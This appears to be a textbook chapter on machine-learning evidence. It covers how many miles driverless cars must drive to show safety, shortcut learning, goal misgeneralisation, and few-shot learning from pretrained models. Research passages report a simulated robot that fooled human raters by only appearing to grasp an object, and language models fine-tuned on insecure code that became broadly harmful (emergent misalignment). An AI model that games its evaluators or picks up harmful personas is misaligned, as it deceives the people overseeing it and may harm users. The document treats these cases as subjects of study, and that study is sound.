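The trials must also be independent. Three hundred video frames from the same half-minute of driving may provide little more evidence than one trial. A low overall error rate is also weak evidence about rare situations. If a stopped school bus appears in one trial out of 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that a test of 300 trials will not include one.

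### How many miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that the same arithmetic gives enormous numbers for driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked them out for RAND, a research organisation. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the number of miles without a failure needed for a confidence level *C* is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Road crashes in America killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe as human drivers, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives six weeks for 10,000 cars, but those cars would be on the roads before anyone knew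 whether they were safe enough.

A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which at that rate means 8.8 billion miles of driving. More common events take far less driving to measure. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a fleet's crash rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths, and that developers would need other kinds of evidence.

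Ten years later, Waymo has driven nearly that far. In September 2026, it reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over that distance with human drivers, so even a fleet with no deaths would fall just short of the 95 per cent standard. Waymo says on its safety data page that it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately.

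The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. Waymo's own figures show 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers have in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'.

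The result depends partly on judgement. Until the federal reporting rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even minor bumps. The IIHS researchers therefore reviewed 736 crashes of several companies' automated cars and judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported 22 per cent of them. Only 64 of those crashes involved Waymo cars without a human driver. A less generous reading of the reports would have narrowed the gap, though closing it would take about 200 crashes.

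These results make it plausible that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, but crashes that damage cars and crashes that kill people can have different causes. Waymo has tried to test this more directly by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence depends on how accurately the simulation predicts what the other people would have done.

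Waymo combines the miles from all versions of its software because splitting them by version would leave too few for each comparison. Studies of other car safety systems often combine versions too. But Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes a fixed failure rate, and each update may change that rate, so a strict test of the newest version would have to start again from zero miles.

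## When the examples fit more than one rule

Passing 300 trials without a mistake is evidence that a program has a low error rate only on cases like those in the trials. Another program may pass the same trials by following a different rule, and the two may give different answers on new cases.

Suppose the workshop photographs its 300 objects in place. Chairs are usually in front of a grey wall and tables in front of a brick one, and in 99 per cent of cases the wall alone gives the right label. A program could learn to use either the shape of the object or the wall behind it. The two rules give different labels only when an object is in front of the wrong wall, which happens in about three of the 300 photographs. The chance that there are no such photographs is again about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰), and then both rules fit the training set perfectly. Even three may not be enough to show which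 rule is right, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from labelling mistakes, and a labeller who gets one label in a hundred wrong would make about three mistakes.

Testing on more photographs from the same room hardly helps, because the wall rule scores about 99 per cent whether the test has 300 photographs or 10,000. In the larger test, the rule mislabels all of the roughly 100 objects in front of the wrong wall, but somebody has to look through those mistakes and notice what they have in common. If the wall matched the object every time, there would be no mistakes. The trouble appears when the workshop moves its stock to a showroom with grey walls throughout, and the program labels every table a chair.

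The wall is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training examples but is not what the task is about. The move to the showroom is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a program is used on and those in its training distribution. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many apparently separate failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning. It adds that psychologists and educators know of similar problems in animals and students, so shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems.

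The worse program can even score higher on a test. If the best shape rule that training finds is right 97 per cent of the time, the wall rule beats it on every test in the old room. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) gives a real example, a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The messages contained giveaways such as header lines and authors' names. The researchers trained another version after people had removed many of these giveaways, and tested both on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects.

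| Program | Messages from the same groups | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the usual test would have picked the first program, which did only slightly better than a coin toss on the web pages.

### Wolves in the snow

The same researchers planted a shortcut to see whether people would notice it. They chose 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an existing network. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

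The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten of the students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed the same photographs with the parts that had most influenced each answer highlighted. After seeing these, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

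This classifier was part of an experiment on the students, although people often cite it as a network that accidentally learned to detect snow. The experiment can't show how often such shortcuts arise when nobody arranges them. It does show that eight right answers out of ten can reassure trained people even when the two wrong ones contain the clue to the shortcut.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

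ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, tests whether image recognisers depend on seeing objects in their usual settings. Most collections of photographs come from the internet, where people tend to show things in their normal places and from flattering angles. *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021) explains that ObjectNet consists entirely of new photographs, taken with control over the camera's viewpoint. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), its chairs, teapots and T-shirts vary more than ImageNet's in rotation, size and how much of each object is hidden. To keep ObjectNet a test, its licence forbids researchers to fine-tune models on the photographs.

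The two collections share 113 categories. The recognisers of the time did about 40 to 45 per cent worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but odd angles may not explain the whole drop. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that ImageNet photographs often show one object alone, while ObjectNet photographs show several. If a network answers "desk" for a chair beside a desk, the test counts a mistake even though the desk is in the picture. The paper proposes cutting out the labelled object and testing on it alone.

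GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models lost accuracy on *AdaLoop*'s puzzles from outside its training distribution, and two weaker models, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fell from about 30 per cent to below 15. None of them had trained on the benchmark's own examples, so the drop may simply mean that the second set of puzzles is harder.

### Fifty networks with the same score

If the shift alone caused these failures, networks with identical training should fail in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all from the same starting point,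 a network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Two copies disagree, ImageNet photographs from the shared categories | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Two copies disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

All the copies of a network scored within a fraction of a percentage point of one another on ImageNet, yet two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for half the photographs in ObjectNet. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because networks that are usually wrong can be wrong in many ways. The results on pixelated photographs are clearer evidence, as the copies of ResNet-50 averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 0.1 points on clear photographs. Two copies with the same ImageNet score could easily differ by five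 points on pixelated photographs, and the ImageNet score was almost no use for predicting which would do better.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many programs that do equally well on the usual test. They distinguish this from a conflict between the test and the task. For example, surgeons sometimes mark suspicious patches of skin with ink before photographing them. The marks reflect the surgeon's judgement, which may rest on things the camera missed, so a program has to use the ink to get the best score on such photographs. With an underspecified procedure, by contrast, a program that uses the right features would score just as well as the others, but nothing in the training or the test ensures that the procedure returns it.

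The same problem appeared in a medical system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the system were trained on pictures from four types of camera, then tested on pictures from a fifth. Accuracy varied more from copy to copy on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar cameras, but differed markedly in reliability on the fifth. A hospital with that camera would have got a better or worse system depending on a random number used in training.

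### Counting the legs that ought to be there

A system asked how many legs a dog in a photograph has could count them, or it could recognise the dog and answer "four". These two rules give the same answer for nearly every photograph of a dog, so ordinary photographs can't show which one the system uses.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made pictures that separate the two. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 familiar animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Then they tested five leading vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. The models made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered subjects, but gave the right number of legs for only 2.1 per cent of the altered animals. They averaged 17 per cent correct over seven kinds of test, which also included logos, flags and chessboards. About three-quarters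 of all their answers would have been right for the usual version.

The models' image-processing parts had apparently detected the extra legs, since a simple classifier trained on their output answered the leg question correctly 95 per cent of the time. Removing the background raised the average score from 17 to 38 per cent, as one would expect if recognising the whole scene leads the models to give the usual answer.

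*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer models. It used 554 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair were the same except for the number of some part, such as a car's wheels or a rabbit's ears. Each question had four possible answers.

| | Ordinary picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
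| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures but did worse on altered ones than two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6 per cent) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1 per cent). These scores can't show how much models have improved since Vo and colleagues' test, because the pictures and the form of the questions differ.

Of the models' wrong answers, 77 per cent were the usual number. If the models were merely bad at counting, their wrong answers would have been spread over different numbers. They also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added. Calling a parrot "this animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture must have prompted the usual answer.

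Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models process the pictures more carefully. Warning them that some pictures were altered and telling them to count only what was visible raised the average score on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also added 4.3 points. The main test had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and switching it on in four of them added 3.8 points. These gains were all far smaller than the 48-point gap between the models and people.

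### Teaching a goal by comparison

A goal can also have a shortcut. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks people can recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second network, a reward model, to supply the formula. Their procedure repeats four steps:

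1. The robot or game player acts, and the program records clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices so far.
4. The robot trains to get a high reward from the reward model.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the total for the clip is *R*. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two totals into the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

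P(A preferred) = e^(*R*_A) / (e^(*R*_A) + e^(*R*_B))

This is the logistic function from the chair classifier, applied to the difference *R*_A − *R*_B. Suppose the reward model gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 1.5, so the formula gives A a 0.38 probability of being picked. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97. The slope of the loss is −0.62 for A's total and 0.62 for B's. If training could move the totals directly, one step of size 1 would change them to 1.62 and 0.88, and A's probability would rise to 0.68. In practice, training changes the reward model's parameters, which also affects the totals of similar clips.

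People make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. The reward model therefore never predicts a choice with more than 95 per cent confidence. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most.

A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from about 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also gives a hand-written reward, which took two hours to write. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height and with two other quantities. This reward also produced a backflip, though OpenAI thought it much less elegant. The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show how well a stranger would have taught Hopper.

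Nine hundred answers were enough because people only had to specify the goal. Hopper learned to control its body in about 70 hours of simulated practice, which needed no human labels.

A reward model can fit every comparison and still be wrong about clips that nobody has compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the clips came from players that could hardly play. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't learn to score them, so rallies became very long. A reward for not losing points and a reward for winning them had presumably ranked the early clips in much the same way. Collecting new comparisons as the player improved helped to distinguish the two.

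More comparisons don't help if the people making them can't see the difference. OpenAI's post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. People couldn't distinguish this from a real grasp, so their votes fit both "grasps the object" and "looks as if it grasps the object". The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

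The form of the reward model matters as well. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes teaching Hopper a double backflip with 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed, because a single moment doesn't show whether it belongs to the first rotation or the second. A model that also used the preceding moments succeeded.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

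Unlike the reward in the robot-hand example, this one was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward in training. A repeat of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) used 100,000 training levels, but the coin was at the end of every level, so none separated the two goals.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the network gets stuck or dies. By "goal" they mean the reward the behaviour seems to pursue, and they accept that other descriptions might fit. For instance, the network might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, but further tests favoured "go right".

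A network can learn a wrong goal that has nothing to do with position. The researchers trained another network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training mazes gave no grounds for calling this a mistake, because the target in them had always been both yellow and a line. In another maze, which had more chests than keys during training, networks earned a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. When there were more keys than chests, the networks kept collecting keys they had no use for.

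### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Language models can learn much more from a set of examples than the people who chose it intended. Fine-tuning means training an already trained system further on a smaller set of examples for one task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on computer code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Two rules fit such examples: write insecure code, or act like someone willing to harm the user.

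*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a security course. The harmful interpretation no longer fitted the examples.

The 2026 paper also offers evidence on why the model learns the broad rule. It identifies a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data and already present in the model before fine-tuning. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. So the model seems to have already had a "harmful character", and adjusting that may be an easier way to fit the examples than learning a rule that applies only to code.

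Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrower rule by varying the training schedule for one such set of examples. They found no convincing case of a run that fitted the examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This doesn't prove that no such solution exists, but it suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily reach one.

The rates are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure can confuse harmful intent with a general loss of ability. However, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that, across several families of models, a trait's strength in the area of the training examples often predicts its strength in other areas.

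### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to break the coincidence in the training data. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved Langosco and colleagues' results, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins placed anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. A network that had learned to find cheese in one corner kept relying on location until the cheese appeared over quite a large area in training.

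The share can mislead, however, because 2 per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, but 2 per cent of 300 photographs is only six. If the workshop put each of those six objects in front of a randomly chosen wall, about three would end up in front of their usual one. It would do better to photograph every object in front of both walls. The wall rule would then be right only half the time, on the training set as well as on any test.

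This works only for cues that somebody has thought of. The floor, the lighting and the photographer's habits may also differ between chairs and tables. A much larger and more varied collection deals with some cues that nobody listed. BiT, which was trained on such a collection, scored twice as high on ObjectNet as ResNet-50, but it was also a bigger network, and it still got nearly half the photographs wrong. Variety can also strengthen the wrong rule. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects increased the broad misbehaviour.

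People can also look for a shortcut and remove it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, members of the public who knew nothing about machine learning read explanations of the program that sorted religious messages and deleted words that seemed irrelevant. The work passed from person to person over three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total for each chain and made the program much more accurate on the new web pages. Counterexamples help less when they come after training. Vo and colleagues put examples such as five-legged pumas in the models' instructions, but this didn't help, and some models' replies expressed doubt about the examples.

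Training across several environments can expose shortcuts, because they often vary from place to place. If grey walls go with chairs in 99 per cent of one workshop's photographs and 60 per cent of another's, but chairs have the same shape in both, a method that favours stable relationships should choose the shape. It can't if both workshops have the same walls. The retinal system shows a limit in practice, since training it on pictures from four types of camera did not determine how it would treat pictures from a fifth. But that system used ordinary training, so it doesn't test the methods designed to look for stable relationships.

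A program could instead detect unfamiliar inputs and decline to answer. One way is to train several copies and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but copies that have all learned the same shortcut will agree with one another when it fails. Two copies of BiT gave the same answer for 74.7 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs. Each was right on only 52.0 per cent, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 22.7 per cent, which is nearly half of each copy's mistakes. Some of these may be cases where both named another object in the picture. The warning would also go off for 9.4 per cent of the ImageNet photographs from the same categories.

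*CoinRun* reports that an agent pursued the coin after learning further in the changed levels without any information about rewards there. This method requires access to the new conditions before mistakes matter, which a driverless car may not have.

Asking a person leaves that person to solve the problem. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, people's answers ranged from half as useful as perfect answers to equally useful, except on one task where they were better. In the video game Qbert, a program trained on people's comparisons of short clips failed to get past the first level, perhaps because the clips were confusing. Asking people about cases where the reward models disagreed is meant to save their time, but it made the results worse on some tasks. A person can also answer wrongly, as Waymo's remote assistant did about the school bus.

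### How written rules fail

Written rules also fail on cases that nobody foresaw, such as the upturned trash can, and they can contain shortcuts, such as the 60 cm cut-off for chairs. But these mistakes are easier to trace, because a programmer can find the responsible line and see which other cases it affects. The photograph classifier has no line about walls, so somebody has to suspect that it relies on the wall, then test it with photographs on which the two rules give different answers. They have to test again after retraining, because the new copy may have learned another shortcut.

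Written rules may also give no answer in an unforeseen case. The experts' soybean rules sometimes gave no diagnosis, so the grower at least knew to ask someone. A classifier that has only two labels and can't decline to answer will call a bicycle a chair or a table, and may give that label a probability of 0.99 if the wall behind the bicycle is grey.

Written rules can also fail unnoticed. A tax program that uses last year's threshold still produces plausible amounts, and nothing in its output shows that the law has changed. But a tax official can compare the threshold in the program with the one in the statute. When the player runs skilfully to the end of every level, the only sign of a problem is the coin it left behind, which someone has to be looking for to notice.

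## What earlier training adds to a few hundred examples

A workshop with 300 labelled photographs can now start from a network already trained on millions or billions of other pictures, instead of from random weights. Researchers call this earlier training pretraining. The workshop then only needs its own examples to connect its labels to features that the network already computes. The right rule can be much shorter when its terms are these features, which may include backs, seats and legs, rather than pixels.

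### A small last step

The simplest way to use a pretrained network is to freeze it, leaving its parameters as they are. The frozen network turns each photograph into a list of features. Training then fits only a linear classifier, like the last layer of the chair recogniser, to these features.

Suppose the list has only two features and the workshop has labelled four photographs.

| Photograph | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
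|---|---|---|
| Dining chair | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Armchair | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Side table | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Desk | 0.4 | 0.6 |

One way to fit the classifier needs no gradient descent. The chairs average (0.8, 0.3) and the tables (0.3, 0.7), and a new photograph gets the label of the nearer average. Written out, that comparison is a linear rule, in which a positive score means "chair":

score = 0.5*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂ − 0.075

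Each weight is the difference between the two averages for that feature, and the last number puts the boundary halfway between the averages. A rocking chair with the features (0.6, 0.3) scores 0.105, so it counts as a chair. Only three numbers had to be learned from the four photographs.

Real networks produce longer lists of numbers, but the classifier trained on them is still small. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* (Engelmann and Bernabeu, 2025) describes a network that summarises a photograph of the retina in 384 numbers. A classifier for one disease then has 385 parameters, including the bias. Fine-tuning an older and larger retinal network for the same kind of task adjusts 303,302,657 parameters. On three collections of images, the small classifier did significantly better in 11 comparisons and the fine-tuned network in nine. The two started from different pretrained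 networks, so the result shows that a good pretrained network can make up for a lack of fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning is useless.

A good pretrained network helps mainly because it gives similar feature lists to similar objects. If the chairs lie close together, a rule with small weights can separate them from the tables, and training that penalises large weights will find such a rule. The small number of parameters doesn't explain the advantage, since 385 are still enough to memorise 300 photographs. Unless the feature lists line up in some special way, a linear classifier with 384 features can fit any labels on up to 385 examples, including random ones, though random labels would generally need much larger weights.

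### One photograph of each thing

In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues tested classifiers of this kind on 11 standard image collections, including everyday objects, pets, cars, aircraft and satellite images. The table gives the average accuracy. CLIP and PE-Core-L learned from pictures paired with text, so they can use a category's name as well as photographs of it. DINOv3 learned from pictures alone.

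| Frozen network | Name only | 1 example per category | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3% | 71.1% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| DINOv3 | – | 62.0% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| PE-Core-L | 83.8% | 87.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

PE-Core-L does better with one example per category than CLIP does with 16. Bensaid and colleagues tested several more elaborate methods on the same PE-Core-L features, and the methods did no better than the simple classifier. Most of the improvement over earlier results came from better pretraining.

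They treat a category's name as a few extra photographs. If *n* is the number of real photographs, the network's estimate of a typical chair is

(*n* × average of the photographs + κ × the name) / (*n* + κ)

where the photographs and the name are both lists of features. The number κ is the spread of the photographs within a category divided by the error in the name's position, with both measured as variances. For PE-Core-L, a κ of about 8 worked best. With one photograph, the name gets eight-ninths of the weight, and with 16 it gets a third. DINOv3 has no names to use, which explains its poor result with one example.

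The averages hide large differences between subjects. With one example per category, PE-Core-L was right 98.1 per cent of the time on a collection of common objects but only 70.3 per cent on types of aircraft. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025), which used another frozen network, reports 91.4 per cent with five examples per category and about 92 to 93 per cent with ten or twenty, so accuracy on ordinary pictures can level off after a few examples. Bensaid and colleagues stopped at 16 examples, so their results don't show what 100 would add.

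The network that supplies the classifier's features may also have been pretrained on pictures much like the test ones, even if the classifier was not. Bensaid and colleagues note that DINOv3's developers collected web images by their similarity to existing datasets, but did not list those datasets or document any removal of duplicates.

Good pretraining also reduced the accuracy lost when test pictures differed in kind from the examples. With 16 photographs for each ImageNet category, the PE-Core-L classifier got 84.7 per cent of ordinary test pictures right and averaged 82.8 per cent on four altered collections, including one of sketches. With CLIP, the same method's accuracy fell from 72.1 to 58.5 per cent.

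### One scan of each disease

Medical images look less like pictures on the web, and a few examples achieve less with them. Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *TCLA*, used a frozen network that had learned from 15 million biomedical images with text. Their method corrects the network's scores with a formula computed from the labelled examples. The results below are balanced accuracy, the average of each category's accuracy, so a common diagnosis doesn't dominate.

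| Images | Name only | 1 example per category | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 73.6% | 77.5% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Chest X-rays, tuberculosis | 64.4% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Breast ultrasound | 44.5% | 52.6% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 59.2% | 62.5% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Lung and colon tissue | 49.5% | 80.8% | 91.4% | 93.2% |
| Average of all nine collections | 58.1% | 65.9% | 75.1% | 78.5% |

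These curves are still rising at 16 examples. *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification* (2025) went much further, training 12 networks on 20 to 600 photographs of skin per category. All 12 kept improving markedly in accuracy as examples were added, and the paper concludes that learning from few examples remains challenging.

More specialised pretraining can help. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GloPath*, trained a network on over a million unlabelled images of glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. They then gave a simple classifier one healthy and one scarred example. Shown a new pair, one of each kind, it would rank the scarred one higher 79 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this measure, called ROC-AUC. The network outperformed its rivals at every number of examples tested, up to 100 of each kind, and its lead was largest with very few.

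Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, tried to predict how many chest X-rays would need labelling. They used five normal images for every abnormal one, so 50 abnormal cases made a training set of 300. For each of 21 findings, they fitted a power law to results from small training sets and calculated where it would reach a ROC-AUC of 0.90. With features from XraySigLIP, a network pretrained on X-rays and text, the curve reached 0.90 at 100 abnormal cases or fewer for 13 of the 20 findings with a result. With a network pretrained on everyday photographs, it reached 0.90 only after more than a million cases, or never, for 16 of the 21.

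Some of these predictions look too optimistic. For collapsed lung tissue, the XraySigLIP curve predicted a score of 0.90 after 67 cases, but the measured score was only 0.81 with all the available cases. Two more of the 13 findings stayed below 0.90. A workshop could use the method of training on small subsets and extending the curve, as long as it treated the result as a rough estimate.

A frozen network can't supply a detail it has discarded. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) identifies one such loss in its title. If the feature lists are the same with and without a small lesion, no number of labels will help a linear classifier find it. The network has to be fine-tuned or replaced. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of rare tumours, found that equipment also matters, as training on one to eight slides per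 diagnosis worked better when the training and test slides came from the same scanner.

### Learning in advance how to read a small table

Many small collections are tables of measurements, like the twelve heights in the furniture example. It is harder to pretrain for these, because a column of heights has little in common with a column of blood pressures. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025), gets round this by learning how to learn from a table. Its training repeats the same steps about 130 million times:

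1. A program invents a random network of causes and effects, and uses it to generate a table.
2. The program hides the labels of some of the rows.
3. TabPFN receives the whole table and predicts the hidden labels from the others.
4. Gradient descent adjusts its parameters to make such predictions better.

After training on the invented tables, TabPFN's parameters stay fixed. To sort furniture, a user supplies the 300 labelled rows together with a new one, and TabPFN computes the new row's label in a single pass. It doesn't search for a cut-off, because it has already learned from the invented tables how to infer a label directly from the rows it is given. Those tables also give it an inductive bias towards patterns that arise from a few causes interacting in fairly simple ways. This bias will suit real tables if they arise in the same way.

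Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On 29 classification tasks, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. The methods were scored on a scale from 0 for the worst on each table to 1 for the best. Without tuning for the task, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, averaged 0.752. The gap in accuracy was much smaller than the gap in these scores. TabPFN did about as well with half the rows as the next best method did with all of them.

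Its developers have since extended it to larger tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports results on tables with up to 100,000 rows, where a tuned version beat AutoGluon, a system that combines many methods, at predicting quantities and came close to it at classification. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) covers seven sets of benchmarks. These results come from the developers themselves and provide limited evidence about very small tables. The smallest of the 51 tables in TabArena, the main benchmark in these comparisons, has 748 rows, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

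### A thousand worked solutions, or one problem

Language models offer striking cases of learning from few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions, with worked solutions written by one of Google's Gemini models. They tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems across two exams.

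| Training | AIME problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 8 |
| 1,000 solutions chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 15 |
| All 59,000 solutions | 16 |

The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors. With so few problems, a difference of one or two means little, but training on the chosen thousand clearly gave most of the benefit of training on the full 59,000. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got similar results from 817 solutions, and their model scored 57.1 per cent on the same competition.

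In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on just one problem. In it, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed. The pressure is 4 pounds on 2 square feet at 8 miles per hour, and the task is to find the speed that gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The constant is 4 / (2 × 8³) = 1/256, so the cube of the speed is 32 × 256 / 4 = 2,048 and the speed is about 12.7 miles per hour.

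The model writes many solutions to this problem, and a program checks each final answer. Suppose two out of eight are right. The average reward is then 0.25, so training makes each right solution more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a strength of 0.25. Nobody supplies a worked solution, only a final answer to check against, and for this problem that answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong.

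This training raised the score of a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent on 500 other problems. The model kept improving on them long after it could solve the sail problem nearly every time. But much of the gain came from setting out answers in the form the checker required. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points went beyond that. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

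### A new skill or an old one?

A problem about wind on a sail cannot have taught the model geometry, let alone biology, so it must have learned what it needed for those questions in pretraining. LIMO gives further evidence. When Ye and colleagues used the same solutions to fine-tune an older Qwen model of about the same size, it scored only about 10 per cent on the competition. They attribute the difference to the newer model's better pretraining, and argue that a few good examples show a model how to use knowledge it already has.

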